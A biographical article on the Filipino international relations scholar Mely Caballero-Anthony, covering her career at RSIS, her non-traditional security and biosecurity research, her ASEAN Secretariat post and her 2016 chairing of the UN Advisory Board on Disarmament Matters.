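# Mely Caballero-Anthony: Academic Career, Public Offices and Work on Non-Traditional Security

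## Education and academic career

Mely Caballero-Anthony is a Filipino scholar of international relations. She is a professor at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), a graduate school and think tank within Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore, and heads its Centre for Non-Traditional Security Studies. She is known for writing about how Southeast Asian governments manage conflict and for treating epidemics, disasters and food shortages as security issues. She was a director at the ASEAN Secretariat in 2011–2012 and chaired a United Nations advisory board on disarmament in 2016.

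The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), a regional organisation founded in 1967, has had eleven members since October 2025. Its governments work by consultation and consensus, prefer informal arrangements and stay out of one another's domestic affairs, practices that diplomats and scholars call the ASEAN Way. Non-traditional security is the study of mainly non-military dangers to states and people, such as epidemics, disasters, food shortages and forced migration. It overlaps with human security, an approach which holds that security should protect people rather than states. On this view, security has failed if citizens die of a preventable disease, even if their country faces no threat of invasion. Track two diplomacy means unofficial policy talks among scholars, think tanks and officials acting in a private capacity. Because participants cannot commit their governments, they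 can try out ideas that would be awkward in formal negotiations.

### Education

Caballero-Anthony took a BA and an MA in political science at the University of the Philippines and a PhD in political science at the University of Hong Kong, according to Takumi's report for the Philippine broadcaster GMA News, *Pinay promoted to full professor in prestigious Asian university*. RSIS's 2026 *Centre Staff* page lists the same degrees in abbreviated form. Neither source includes the dates of the degrees.

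Caballero-Anthony appears to have finished her doctorate between 1997 and 2004. In the acknowledgements to her book on ASEAN, *Regional Security in Southeast Asia* (Caballero-Anthony, 2005), she explains that it began as her doctoral dissertation. She thanks the Institute of Southeast Asian Studies in Singapore for taking her on as a research fellow in 1997 and for the grant "to embark on this project". She signed the acknowledgements in November 2004, and the author's note at the back of the book has "Ph.D." after her name. The earlier date assumes that the grant paid for the dissertation research, as her wording suggests.

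She credits James Tang, Amitav Acharya and Khong Yuen Foong with "intellectual guidance" on the dissertation, without giving any of them a formal title. The publication list on RSIS's *Dr Mely Caballero-Anthony* page shows that she worked with two of them. She had contributed a chapter on the Southeast Asian perspective to a 1994 volume on human rights in the Asia-Pacific, edited by Tang. She and Acharya later edited a book on UN peace operations in 2005 and, with Ralf Emmers, two volumes on non-traditional security in 2006.

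In 1992, before the 1994 chapter, she and Somsak Tambunlertchai edited a book on the future of Asia-Pacific economies for the Asian and Pacific Development Centre in Kuala Lumpur. So she had already done several years of regional work when she began the research fellowship.

### ISIS Malaysia and the track two networks

After a brief fellowship in Singapore in 1997, she became a senior analyst later that year at the Institute of Strategic and International Studies (ISIS) in Malaysia. She stayed until 2001 and did much of her early writing on ASEAN there.

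ISIS Malaysia belonged to ASEAN-ISIS, a network of Southeast Asian policy institutes and one of the region's main channels of track two, or unofficial, diplomacy. Caballero-Anthony describes three senior figures at the institute, Mohamed Jawhar Hassan, Noordin Sopiee and Stephen Leong, as her "patient mentors on ASEAN and track two diplomacy". Partner institutes in Jakarta, the Philippines and Thailand lent her research facilities and introduced her to specialists. She credits Jusuf Wanandi, Hadi Soesastro, Kusuma Snitwongse and several others with widening her understanding of track two diplomacy, and names the Filipino scholar Carolina Hernandez as a role model. She also had help from people who had held office, including Surin Pitsuwan, a former Thai foreign minister, and Rodolfo Severino, a former ASEAN secretary-general. She and Surin later published an article together, in 2014, on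 twenty years of human security in ASEAN.

Her writing on track two diplomacy benefits from this access but is not detached. She gave the subject a whole chapter in her 2005 book and later wrote separately about ASEAN-ISIS and the ASEAN People's Assembly. She was writing about a circle she belonged to, and she was open about her sympathies, praising its "dedication to the ASEAN cause" in the acknowledgements.

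While in Kuala Lumpur, Caballero-Anthony published *Mechanisms of dispute settlement* (1998), an article in *Contemporary Southeast Asia* on how ASEAN members handle disputes among themselves. NTU's research catalogue lists 63 Scopus citations for it. She and Jawhar Hassan edited three volumes on the politics and security of the Asia-Pacific, one a year from 1999 to 2001. She also wrote the chapters on Malaysia for two editions of a regional security survey, which was unusual for a Filipino analyst and suggests how well she had settled into the Malaysian institute. She first used "human security" in her titles in 2000, in an article and a book chapter that discussed it alongside "comprehensive security", a broader concept that ASEAN governments already used.

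### From IDSS to a full professorship

She next joined the Institute of Defence and Strategic Studies (IDSS) in Singapore. Tony Tan, then deputy prime minister and defence minister, had launched it in 1996, according to Lim (2018) in *Ex-president Tony Tan appointed chairman of Rajaratnam School of International Studies*. IDSS was the forerunner of RSIS and is now a centre within the school, so she has stayed with the same institution ever since.

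She probably joined RSIS in 2002. At a staff gathering on 27 July 2023, the school gave her a long service award for twenty years (RSIS, 2023), which means that she had joined by the middle of 2003. The school's list of her publications begins in March 2002 with an overview of case studies on health and human security. A paper on the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security dialogue between ASEAN and outside powers, followed in July, and a commentary on US-Philippine relations in October.

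By the time her book came out in 2005, Caballero-Anthony was an assistant professor. According to its author's note, she taught a course on government and politics in Southeast Asia and coordinated the IDSS-Ford Project on Non-Traditional Security in Asia, a subject that would occupy most of her later career. The note also lists her close association with ASEAN-ISIS and with the Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific, a track two body with a wider membership, so she had kept her connections from Malaysia. In the book, which looks back to those years, she argues that the ASEAN Way has changed over time, partly because of people outside government.

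She became an associate professor within a few years. Salzburg Global's *Mely Anthony* profile lists her as an associate professor and head of the centre. Its content dates from about 2008, since it mentions her fellowship at a Salzburg symposium that year and calls the Consortium on Non-Traditional Security Studies in Asia "newly established". She kept the rank for roughly a decade, and still held it in the contributors' notes to the *3rd ASEAN Reader* in 2015, in Planetary Security Initiative's *Mely Caballero-Anthony* profile from her time as chair of the UN board, and in RSIS's news of a research grant in 2017. In those years she also spent three months as a visiting fellow at George Washington University and, according to Climate Diplomacy's *Mely Caballero-Anthony* profile, was a vice-president of the International Studies Association, the discipline's main scholarly body, from 2015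 to 2017.

NTU made her a full professor in 2018. The Philippine ambassador to Singapore, Joseph Del Mar Yap, called her a "global Filipina". Takumi reports that he hoped more Filipino academics would follow. The promotion drew wider notice because Singapore's education minister, Ong Ye Kung, used it as an example in a speech to university presidents at the Times Higher Education World Academic Summit on 26 September 2018.

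Ong was arguing about how the world judges universities. In the text published by the Singapore Ministry of Education, he said that researchers must publish, pass peer review and collect citations to win tenure, and that the same measures then drive the global rankings. An international panel of university heads and company executives that advised Singapore had agreed almost unanimously that the rankings should reflect the many other things universities do. Ong wanted a ranking that measured how well a university works with industry, society and government. Such collaboration would require shared institutions, such as company laboratories on campus, and a change in whom universities reward. He said universities should recognise the "impactful work" that academics do in industry and government, and encourage people to move between the sectors.

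Ong cited Caballero-Anthony's promotion as an example of this last point. He said that she had become a full professor for chairing the UN board and serving at the ASEAN Secretariat, and that the university had recognised her "for her work outside of the university". His other examples were the experts from Alibaba and Google who were teaching artificial intelligence at Singapore's universities, and the Harvard Kennedy School, where academics can leave for government and come back.

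She fitted Ong's argument well, since RSIS had seconded her to the ASEAN post and she had returned to the school afterwards. But the speech is weak evidence of why NTU promoted her, because Ong was a politician looking for a case that suited his theme, and he said nothing about her research. She had by then published dozens of articles and chapters, and Columbia University Press published her *Negotiating Governance on Non-Traditional Security in Southeast Asia and Beyond* in the same year. This work very likely counted too. The safer reading is that her public posts helped, and that Ong wanted other universities to give weight to such posts. The GMA News story is not independent evidence, because it takes its explanation of the promotion from the speech.

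### Chairs and other honours

NTU awarded her the President's Chair in International Relations and Security Studies in 2021. According to RSIS, the university uses such chairs to recognise the achievements of faculty at different stages of their careers. Her colleagues Kumar Ramakrishna and Li Mingjiang received Provost's Chairs at the same time.

RSIS's 2026 staff page lists her as Ngee Ann Kongsi Professor of International Relations and no longer mentions the President's Chair. A copy of her RSIS biography that lists publications up to September 2024 still gives the older title, so she most likely changed chairs between autumn 2024 and 2026.

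The chair's history may help narrow down when Caballero-Anthony took it up. RSIS set up the chair in November 2007 to bring well-known scholars to the school, with S$3 million from the Ngee Ann Kongsi, a Singapore charitable foundation, and a matching government grant. Its past holders were visitors, most of whom stayed for a few days or weeks. The latest was Barry Buzan of the London School of Economics, from 6 to 15 April 2026. If the chair has only one holder at a time, Caballero-Anthony took it up after Buzan left. But the school may well give the title to a resident professor and a visitor at once, so she could have held it earlier.

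Contrary to the staff page, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), where she is a senior fellow, and the World Economic Forum still list her as holding the President's Chair, in UNIDIR's 2026 *Mely Caballero-Anthony* page and the Forum's *Mely Caballero Anthony* profile. Their agreement is weak evidence, because both appear to come from older RSIS text. Both call her associate dean for "External Engagement", but RSIS was already using "International Engagement" in July 2023. The older wording matches the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *Mely Caballero-Anthony* biography, which follows the RSIS version almost word for word.

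Most public profiles of Caballero-Anthony derive from her RSIS biography, as a small discrepancy over dates also suggests. The biography's opening paragraphs date her membership of an International Studies Association task force on the Global South to 2018–2021, but the list of memberships further down the same page gives 2019–2022. UNIDIR and the World Economic Forum both give the first dates. A fact that appears in five profiles may therefore have been checked once or not at all. Her 2005 acknowledgements are better evidence for her early career, since she wrote them herself within a few years of the events.

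Besides holding the associate deanship, Caballero-Anthony has chaired the school's review committee on promotion and tenure and has sat on the advisory board of NTU's Academic Council since 2021. She is also an adjunct professor of public health at the National University of Singapore.

Her published record lists no prizes or state decorations. RSIS's list of honours for 2017 to 2025 includes national medals for several people connected with the school and scholarly prizes for some of her colleagues, but its only entries for her are the 2021 chair and a series of research grants. The largest grant, S$438,329 from Singapore's education ministry, went to a project on humanitarian operations in Asia that she co-led. She has continued to publish since the change of chair, and RSIS's *External Publications* list has two policy reports that she wrote with colleagues in March and April 2026.

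## Heading the Centre for Non-Traditional Security Studies

The centre that Caballero-Anthony heads began in 1999 as a research programme at IDSS. The Ford Foundation, an American charity, paid for two phases of work. For the first, IDSS commissioned 26 scholars to write about non-military dangers in Southeast Asia. In July 2001 it presented their findings to senior military officers, academics and journalists, according to NTS-Asia's *History & evolution*. Caballero-Anthony coordinated the second phase, which began in January 2003 and covered all of Asia. Its researchers studied how governments come to treat issues such as migration as security threats, and whether this leads to better policy.

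RSIS turned the programme into a centre in 2008. Singapore's environment minister, Yaacob Ibrahim, launched it on 6 May, and Surin Pitsuwan, by then secretary-general of ASEAN, gave the keynote address. RSIS's *History* describes the centre as the first institute in the Asia-Pacific to specialise in non-traditional security. It started with three programmes, on pandemics, climate change and energy.

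Caballero-Anthony probably led the centre from the start, though the date of her appointment is unclear. Salzburg Global listed her as head of the centre around 2008, as did RSIS in a notice dated 29 May 2009. RSIS also names Ralf Emmers, her co-editor on the 2006 volumes, as a former acting head. He most likely stood in for her in 2011–2012, when she was at the ASEAN Secretariat.

### Funders and audiences

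In 2009, the MacArthur Foundation in the United States gave the centre its first large grant, US$2.2 million over three years. This was the largest award to any of the 27 institutes in the foundation's US$68 million Asia Security Initiative. Caballero-Anthony was the principal investigator. The centre led a group of seven institutes that studied "internal challenges", meaning problems that start within a country and may spread across its borders. As a result, the centre set up a new programme on internal and cross-border conflict.

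Two governments then paid for more specific work. In 2012 Canada's International Development Research Centre chose the centre to manage a three-year research partnership between ASEAN countries and Canada that included fellowships and meetings. In 2013 the Singapore government chose the centre to lead a two-year project on food security. According to RSIS, the project included a model of how much food would be available to Singapore as the climate and regional trade changed.

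In RSIS's undated *Welcome Message by Centre Head*, written after these grants, Caballero-Anthony recalled that the centre had grown "from a modest outfit" to 11 full-time staff working on six themes, including health, water and food. She said she wanted to reach researchers, policy analysts, policymakers, non-governmental organisations and the media. The centre now has programmes on biosecurity, nuclear safety and security, planetary health, and women, peace and security, alongside its older work on climate, energy and food.

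The centre reaches officials most quickly through the RSIS Commentary, a short article on current events. RSIS lists about fifty by Caballero-Anthony, alone or with others, published between October 2002 and August 2024. She often published within days of an emergency. Her commentary on the Nepal earthquake of 25 April 2015 appeared two days later, and one on the new virus in Wuhan came out on 31 January 2020. Her policy reports, which have more room for recommendations, cover subjects including rice stockpiles, dengue and migrant workers' wages. The centre also holds roundtables and workshops for officials and specialists. Its training includes mentoring for young scholars through a network of institutes that it coordinates.

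These lists document the centre's topics, funding and output in some detail, but they are poor evidence of influence on policy, since a minister may read a commentary without changing policy. The food project has the clearest link to a government, because Singapore chose the centre to do research that it wanted, but this doesn't show whether the government acted on the results.

### The NTS-Asia Consortium

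The Consortium of Non-Traditional Security Studies in Asia, or NTS-Asia, is slightly older than the centre. Fourteen research institutes, led by RSIS, founded it with Ford funding at a meeting on 8 and 9 January 2007. The founders included the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, the Bangladesh Institute of International and Strategic Studies and the Indian organisation Women in Security, Conflict Management and Peace. According to NTS-Asia, its secretary-general at the time was Amitav Acharya, who had advised Caballero-Anthony on her dissertation. She took over in 2008 and has held the post since.

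The consortium had 20 members by 2009 and about 30 after a relaunch in February 2016. NTS-Asia now gives the number as 31. The members it lists include the Centre for Strategic and International Studies in Jakarta, the Korea Institute for National Unification, a research centre at the University of Sydney and her former employer in Malaysia, the Institute of Strategic and International Studies. Another member, Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, is part of the defence ministry, so some of the consortium's researchers work inside governments.

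The Ford grant paid for members to meet each year, compare findings and draft policy recommendations. RSIS's *NTS-Asia Consortium* also lists a shared database of publications, a quarterly newsletter, mentoring for young scholars and help finding research partners. The relaunch put more emphasis on younger researchers. The NTS Centre acts as the secretariat, and Margareth Sembiring, a research fellow there, manages it under Caballero-Anthony. The consortium is mainly a channel for exchange among researchers. It has no power over its members' research, and each institute still has to reach its own government by itself.

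### Grants since 2016

Caballero-Anthony's RSIS profile lists six research grants from 2016 onwards.

| Period | Funder | Subject | Amount | Her role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2019 | Singapore Ministry of Education | Coordination of humanitarian operations in Asia | S$438,328 | Co-principal investigator |
| 2019–2022 | Singapore Ministry of Education | Nuclear governance in the Asia-Pacific | S$67,410 | Principal investigator |
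| 2020–2021 | Economic Research Institute for ASEAN and East Asia | ASEAN's use of digital technology for food security | US$30,000 | Principal investigator |
| 2022–2023 | GIZ, the German development agency | Digital supply chains for climate-smart farming, with ASEAN and India | S$140,000 | Principal investigator |
| 2022–2024 | NTU | Planetary health and the lessons of the pandemic | S$10,440 | Principal investigator |
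| 2023–2026 | Effective Giving, a philanthropic organisation | Biosecurity governance in Asia | S$849,255 | Co-principal investigator and team lead |

Her grant funding shifted from disaster relief towards biosecurity, with smaller projects on nuclear matters and food in between. The biosecurity grant is larger than the other five combined, but the profile describes it as a grant for establishing the Asia Centre for Health Security, so the sum may cover more than her own project. She led the four smaller grants alone and shared leadership of the two largest.

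Her interests changed less than one might infer from her grants. She wrote about SARS, a severe respiratory disease, as a "security priority" in April 2003, and about Southeast Asia's plans for nuclear power in July 2007, twelve years before the nuclear grant. In at least these two cases, funders seem to have funded subjects she already worked on. The profile omits the MacArthur grant, and Nanyang Technological University lists a Ford Foundation grant, with no amount, on which she was co-investigator from 2010 to 2024.

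### From grant to findings: nuclear governance

One of the smaller grants funded a nuclear project, on which Caballero-Anthony worked with Julius Cesar Trajano, a research fellow at the centre. In 2022 they edited a book, *Nuclear Governance in the Asia-Pacific*, and published a journal article, *Examining Southeast Asia's Diplomacy on Nuclear Disarmament and Nuclear Security*. In the article they thank the education ministry for a Tier 1 grant (RG52/19). Her profile lists the nuclear grant under the same scheme without a number, but the subject and dates match, so this is almost certainly the same grant. Judging by its title and date, the book probably came from the project too.

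The article deals first with the part Southeast Asian states played in the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 countries adopted in July 2017. Caballero-Anthony and Trajano read the ten ASEAN members' statements at the United Nations, along with working papers, regional declarations and action plans. They also interviewed nuclear experts and officials online in August 2020, mainly about cooperation between the region's nuclear regulators.

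They found broad support for the ban treaty. Nine of the ten members voted for it, and a Thai ambassador, Thani Thongphakdi, had chaired the working group that prepared the way for negotiations. Singapore abstained, objecting to unclear language, the absence of several countries and the lack of time to settle contradictory positions. It also wanted the text to protect states' obligations under other treaties. By 2022 six members had ratified the treaty, while Indonesia, Brunei and Myanmar had signed but not ratified it. Caballero-Anthony and Trajano attributed such delays to slow domestic legal work and warned against reading them as a loss of support.

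They attribute the support to the region's 1995 treaty, which made Southeast Asia a nuclear-weapon-free zone. Most ASEAN governments saw the global ban as an extension of that treaty. None of the five recognised nuclear powers had signed the regional treaty's protocol, so the ban gave ASEAN another way to press its case.

Caballero-Anthony and Trajano also argue that ASEAN states helped write the ban. They point out that a joint ASEAN statement called for a prohibition on possessing, testing, using and transferring nuclear weapons, and that Article 1 contains one. The Philippines asked for help for states that would struggle to comply, and Article 7 provides for it. These matches suggest ASEAN influence but don't prove it, because many other governments wanted the same prohibitions, and one of the working papers cited came from a group of countries in several nuclear-weapon-free zones. The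 evidence for what ASEAN governments said they wanted is much stronger, since it comes from their own statements.

The second half of the article is about nuclear security, which means keeping nuclear and radioactive material away from criminals and terrorists. All ASEAN members use such material in medicine, industry or farming, though none has nuclear weapons. Their regulators cooperate through a network called ASEANTOM, which has run yearly workshops on nuclear forensics since 2016. More experienced members, such as Thailand and Vietnam, help others, such as Laos and Cambodia. But several countries had not joined important security conventions, and ASEANTOM could only encourage them to join and change their laws, because ASEAN bars interference in members' affairs.

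### Biosecurity

Caballero-Anthony now leads the Biosecurity and International Security area at the Asia Centre for Health Security in Singapore. Biosecurity means protecting dangerous biological material, and the knowledge and equipment for handling it, from theft, misuse or release. The centre lists three projects in *Professor Mely Caballero-Anthony*: a survey of biosecurity in Southeast Asia, a study of how ASEAN could build trust under the Biological Weapons Convention, and work on emerging technologies.

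The survey began with a roundtable that she chaired in Singapore on 23 and 24 July 2024. It brought together 25 people from Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand, according to NTS-Asia's *RSIS Roundtable on "Emerging Biosecurity Landscape in Southeast Asia"*. They came from public health, security, universities and the biotechnology industry. Caballero-Anthony, Trajano and their colleagues Jose Ma. Luis Montesclaros and Jeselyn released the RSIS report *Emerging Biosecurity Landscape in Southeast Asia* on 16 September 2024. RSIS published a monograph under the same title in March 2026, with chapters by other researchers on Singapore, Indonesia and the Mekong countries.

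In the monograph, Caballero-Anthony, Trajano and colleagues (2026) compare countries' laws and views of the risks. They argue that Western governments have worried mainly about biological weapons and terrorism, while Southeast Asian governments came to biosecurity through the control of infectious disease. Interest rose after SARS in 2003, faded for lack of money and awareness, and returned with COVID-19. They mistakenly attribute more than 750 SARS deaths to four Southeast Asian countries, which had fewer than 40 of the 774 deaths worldwide. This error doesn't affect their argument about government priorities.

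Most of the gaps they identify are administrative. Policymakers know too little about biosecurity, health and security agencies work together too little, and countries lack common standards. They recommend joint training, shared protocols, national lists of sensitive biological materials and regional networks for sharing knowledge.

The same four researchers looked more closely at dual-use research in *Dual-Use Research of Concern Landscape in Southeast Asia*, a peer-reviewed review article published in *Applied Biosafety* in 2025. Dual-use research of concern is peaceful research that others could easily turn to harmful ends. The researchers conclude that the region is underprepared for it despite progress on laboratory safety. They attribute this partly to countries having faced different threats and to other biosecurity problems competing for attention. A single regional rule would therefore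 be hard to agree on, which helps explain why they favour guidelines and cooperation.

ASEAN leaders issued a declaration on biosafety and biosecurity on 9 October 2024, about three weeks after the first report. The declaration reflects similar worries about uneven capacity and laws. The report probably did not shape it, since governments usually negotiate such texts for months. The roundtable in July might have had some effect, but there is no evidence that it did.

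### Statements on artificial intelligence

Caballero-Anthony has co-authored two publications on AI, both from 2025 and about its use in biology. She is the third author of each, after Trajano and Jeselyn. Those two had already published the commentary *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* without her in May, so the argument may have started with them.

In an August commentary, *Strengthening Transparency at the AI-Biotech Nexus*, the three warn of "novice uplift", the possibility that AI could help people with little training to do dangerous biological work. They also say AI could help to detect outbreaks early, trace the source of a biological incident, and perhaps even check compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal verification system. They ask, without answering, how much responsibility AI developers should bear compared with the scientists who use their models.

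They propose that ASEAN use a planned regional biosafety network to discuss AI risks, promote common principles such as accountability and traceability, and train officials in poorer member states. They call this "transparency over verification". The August commentary also proposes a voluntary system for countries to report their policies. In a longer policy report in December, *Convergence of Biotechnologies and Artificial Intelligence*, the three replace this proposal with self-regulation by scientists and companies. This is hard to reconcile with their complaint that private laboratories already do powerful research outside government control. Self-regulation also has the weakness that Caballero-Anthony and Trajano had found in ASEANTOM, since those who most need to change can decline to take part.

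The December report was one of three that the centre presented at a global health security conference in Kuala Lumpur on 12 June 2026. Caballero-Anthony, Trajano and Jeselyn each gave a talk. NTS-Asia's *The Emerging Biosecurity Landscape in Southeast Asia* reports that staff from the ASEAN Secretariat's health division received the panel well and that the panel's ideas "may inform" regional work. This is the organisers' own account, but it shows that her research reached officials who could use it.

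## Posts at the ASEAN Secretariat and the United Nations

In 2011 Caballero-Anthony moved from Singapore to the ASEAN Secretariat in Jakarta on secondment from RSIS. She was Director of External Relations in the Political and Security Community Department until 2012, during Surin Pitsuwan's term as secretary-general.

### External relations at ASEAN

The Secretariat serves ASEAN's governments and doesn't make their foreign policy. Its external relations staff handle relations with the dialogue partners, the outside powers that ASEAN meets regularly, such as China, Japan, India, the United States and the European Union. Member states take turns coordinating relations with each partner, and the staff in Jakarta provide continuity. They prepare meetings, help draft the multi-year plans of action that ASEAN agrees with each partner, and track joint projects. A director in this office knows a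 great deal about the negotiations but has little formal authority over them.

In July 2011, ASEAN's foreign ministers and China agreed on guidelines for carrying out their 2002 declaration on conduct in the South China Sea. In November, the United States and Russia took part as members for the first time in the East Asia Summit, a yearly leaders' meeting that ASEAN convenes. ASEAN was also in talks that year with the five recognised nuclear powers about the protocol to its nuclear-weapon-free zone treaty, which Caballero-Anthony later wrote about with Trajano.

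Ministers and ambassadors negotiated these agreements, so none of this shows what she did herself. RSIS gives her title, department and years in the post but doesn't describe her work there. Its list of her publications suggests that the job took up most of her time. The list has no policy briefs between February 2011 and July 2013, and only one commentary, on floods, between March 2011 and December 2012. She later wrote about ASEAN's central place in regional diplomacy.

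### How the Advisory Board works

Her UN post, on the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters, is much better documented. The board dates from 1978, when the General Assembly held a special session on disarmament. Kim (2017), writing for the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), says the board advises the Secretary-General on arms limitation and disarmament, including UN research, advises on the UN's disarmament information programme, and serves as the board of trustees of UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

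According to UNODA, the Secretary-General chooses the Board's members from all regions of the world for their expertise, and they serve in a personal capacity. In 2016 the Board had fifteen members, plus UNIDIR's director, who sat ex officio. Some members were academics like Caballero-Anthony, and others were serving officials, including Anita Friedt of the US State Department and Fu Cong, China's disarmament ambassador. The officials did not formally speak for their governments, but they probably stayed close to official policy.

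The Board usually meets for three days in New York and three in Geneva each year. Members write short "food-for-thought" papers, outside experts give talks, and the Board agrees on recommendations, which the Secretary-General reports to the General Assembly. These reports are good evidence of the Board's conclusions. They name the members who wrote papers but seldom attribute a view to anyone, so it is hard to tell from them what Caballero-Anthony argued.

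The annex to the United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2013) shows that Caballero-Anthony attended both of the board's sessions that year, so she had joined by 27 February 2013. The reports of the same title for 2014, 2015 and 2016 also list her as a member. Her RSIS biography gives 2017 as the year her membership ended.

### Drones and autonomous weapons

The Board spent much of 2013 and 2014 on new weapons technology. In 2013 it distinguished three kinds of weapon system by how much control a person keeps. In the first, a person controls the system and delegates tasks to it. In the second, the system can select and attack targets by itself, but a supervisor can override it. In the third, the system finds and attacks targets without human control.

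Members agreed that the armed drones then in use belonged to the first kind. Because an operator controlled them in real time, the main concern was whether governments used them lawfully. Fully autonomous weapons raised harder questions, such as whether a machine could comply with the laws of war and whether it should ever decide to kill a person. The Board wanted the Secretary-General to warn of the "possible inherent dangers" of weapons that follow algorithms. It also recommended a thorough study and talks between governments, possibly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particularly cruel or indiscriminate weapons.

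Governments did take up the subject there. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns against autonomous weapons, reported that the UN's disarmament chief, Angela Kane, thanked the Board in March 2014 for its "big impact" in bringing this about. Kane was speaking to the Board itself, and campaigners had also pressed for action, so the Board deserves only part of the credit. The first expert meeting took place in May 2014, although the United Nations report for that year wrongly dates it to March.

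Caballero-Anthony was one of four Board members who wrote papers on emerging technologies for the 2014 sessions. The Board concluded that new technology had outpaced arms control and that developments in separate fields were converging. Synthetic biology, for example, was blurring the line between chemical and biological weapons. The Board recommended a UN study of drones, covering transparency about targeted strikes and accountability for strikes outside active battlefields. It also asked for a new panel of experts on verification (checking whether states keep their disarmament commitments), since the previous panel had last met in 2006.

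### Nuclear weapons and armed groups

In 2015 she wrote one of four papers on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons. Many governments hoped that like-minded states could agree to ban these weapons on humanitarian grounds, as they had with landmines and cluster munitions. The Board believed that a treaty negotiated outside the established forums, without the support of the nuclear-weapon states, was unlikely to succeed in the foreseeable future.

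Two years later, governments adopted the treaty banning nuclear weapons that she and Trajano went on to study. The Board had underestimated the chances of a treaty. Its doubts were more justified if success means disarmament, because no nuclear-armed state has joined.

She also collaborated on papers about armed groups. The Board noted that the deadliest conflicts of the day involved such groups, that they fought mainly with small arms, and that existing laws had done almost nothing to keep them from getting these weapons. Its main proposal was a UN body to monitor incitement to hatred in school textbooks, leaders' speeches and social media. The Board acknowledged that the subject went beyond its immediate mandate.

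### UNIDIR's financial crisis

As trustees, the members also had to deal with UNIDIR running out of money. Governments gave the institute grants for particular projects but little for its permanent staff, and the UN's contribution no longer covered even the cost of the director. In 2014 Caballero-Anthony sat on a five-member subcommittee that examined the institute's finances and administration. A year later the Board warned that UNIDIR would cease to exist by the end of 2015 unless its finances improved.

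UNIDIR's finances did improve. By mid-2016, according to the United Nations report for that year, it had set aside about $1 million for its liabilities and moved its staff onto standard UN contracts. A new revolving fund, which covered short-term cash shortages, was close to its target. The Board declared the crisis over, but donors still preferred to pay for projects, and the Board asked the UN to fund five core posts. Caballero-Anthony chaired the Board in the year of the recovery, though much of the work had begun under her predecessor, István Gyarmati of Hungary.

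### The year as chair

Caballero-Anthony chaired both of the Board's sessions in 2016, in Geneva from 27 to 29 January and in New York from 29 June to 1 July. The Board considered three subjects.

The first was the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have given up nuclear weapons and the five recognised nuclear powers have promised to negotiate disarmament. Its members review it every five years, and the 2015 review had ended without an agreed document. A proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East had been central to the discussions. The Board feared that continued deadlock could make the treaty irrelevant and lead to nuclear "anarchy".

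It suggested a way to restart talks on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. The Secretary-General would ask Britain, Russia and the United States, which had sponsored a 1995 resolution on the zone, to discuss specific proposals. He and the three governments would then invite all the states of the region to prepare a conference. UNIDIR could provide a venue and a secretariat, and the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs could act as facilitator. The plan offered a better procedure but did not resolve the disagreements among the states of the region, which would still have to reach consensus freely.

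On nuclear weapons more generally, the Board thought further deep cuts unrealistic in the short term and looked for smaller steps:

- The treaty's next five-year cycle should concentrate on practical measures to reduce nuclear risks, and on the lessons of North Korea's withdrawal.
- The Secretary-General should press for ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which could not enter into force without eight more countries, among them China, India and the United States.
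- All countries with nuclear weapons should publish how many they have, of what types, and what role the weapons play in their security policies.
- The UN should commission studies of long-range conventional weapons, including hypersonic ones, and of a possible multilateral agreement on intermediate-range missiles.

The missile study was partly meant to help preserve the 1987 treaty that banned such missiles only for the United States and Russia. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

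The second subject, the relationship between sustainable development, security and arms control, was the closest to Caballero-Anthony's own research, and she wrote one of the four papers on it. The Board described the easy availability of weapons as a serious obstacle to development in many countries. It recommended stronger use of the Arms Trade Treaty, better marking and tracing of small arms, and helping governments stop legal weapons from reaching illegal users. It also wanted to limit the military use of emerging technologies while keeping them available for development. The report also records a dissenting argument that disarmament and development are not necessarily directly related.

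The last subject was how terrorists might use cyberattacks to cause harm on the scale of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. No single part of the UN was responsible for this combination of threats. The gap was widest in biology, because the Biological Weapons Convention had no body to verify compliance and the Secretary-General's mechanism could investigate only after an alleged attack. The Board proposed narrowing its 2017 work to cyberattacks on nuclear facilities and cyber threats to biosecurity. Caballero-Anthony returned to the convention's lack of verification in her 2025 publications on biotechnology and AI.

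### Her statement to the First Committee

On 24 October 2016 she presented the Board's work to the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The United Nations' verbatim record, *First Committee 19th meeting* (2016), is the fullest official text of her words from these years, but she spoke "on behalf of the Board" and followed its report closely.

She called on members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to leave their entrenched positions and seek consensus again. She said existing nuclear-weapon-free zones were "instructive" for the Middle East, and gave particular attention to the test-ban treaty, which had opened for signature twenty years earlier. On development, she listed the measures against the illegal trade in small arms. She called the combination of cyber and other threats "an interesting topic for discussion" and said the Board wanted the Secretary-General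 to raise it in his major speeches.

Her omissions are more informative than her small changes of wording. She spoke of transparency in general terms but did not repeat the call for nuclear-armed countries to publish details of their arsenals. For most of the Middle East plan, she referred delegates to the relevant paragraph of the report. Tact may have played a part, but lack of time is an equally good explanation, since the acting chair had asked speakers to be concise. Delegates then questioned the panel for about twenty minutes in an informal session, which the record does not cover.

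The other speakers reported less agreement. The Conference on Disarmament, which negotiates treaties, had again failed to agree on a programme of work. The chair of the Disarmament Commission, a forum open to all UN members, said the commission had made no substantive recommendations to the General Assembly this century. The Advisory Board had a long list of recommendations, but its task was easier because its members could agree to a text without committing any government to it.

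### Artificial intelligence

Trevor Findlay, an Australian academic, took over as chair for 2017. The Board met in Geneva from 25 to 27 January. Its three subjects were the effect of AI on international security, the two cyber threats it had picked out under Caballero-Anthony, and a review it had also requested of a 2002 UN study on disarmament education. AI may have come from the same list of future work as the other two subjects, since that list included the wider subject of emerging technologies.

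The Board's initial conclusions were general. Kim reports that it saw AI as a potentially enormous benefit to international security as well as a threat. It held that international humanitarian law should prevail however armed forces used AI, and that governments should also consider human rights law. Vladimir Orlov, a Russian member, said new technologies were moving from the periphery to the centre of the Secretary-General's attention, according to the PIR Center (2017), the Moscow institute he advised.

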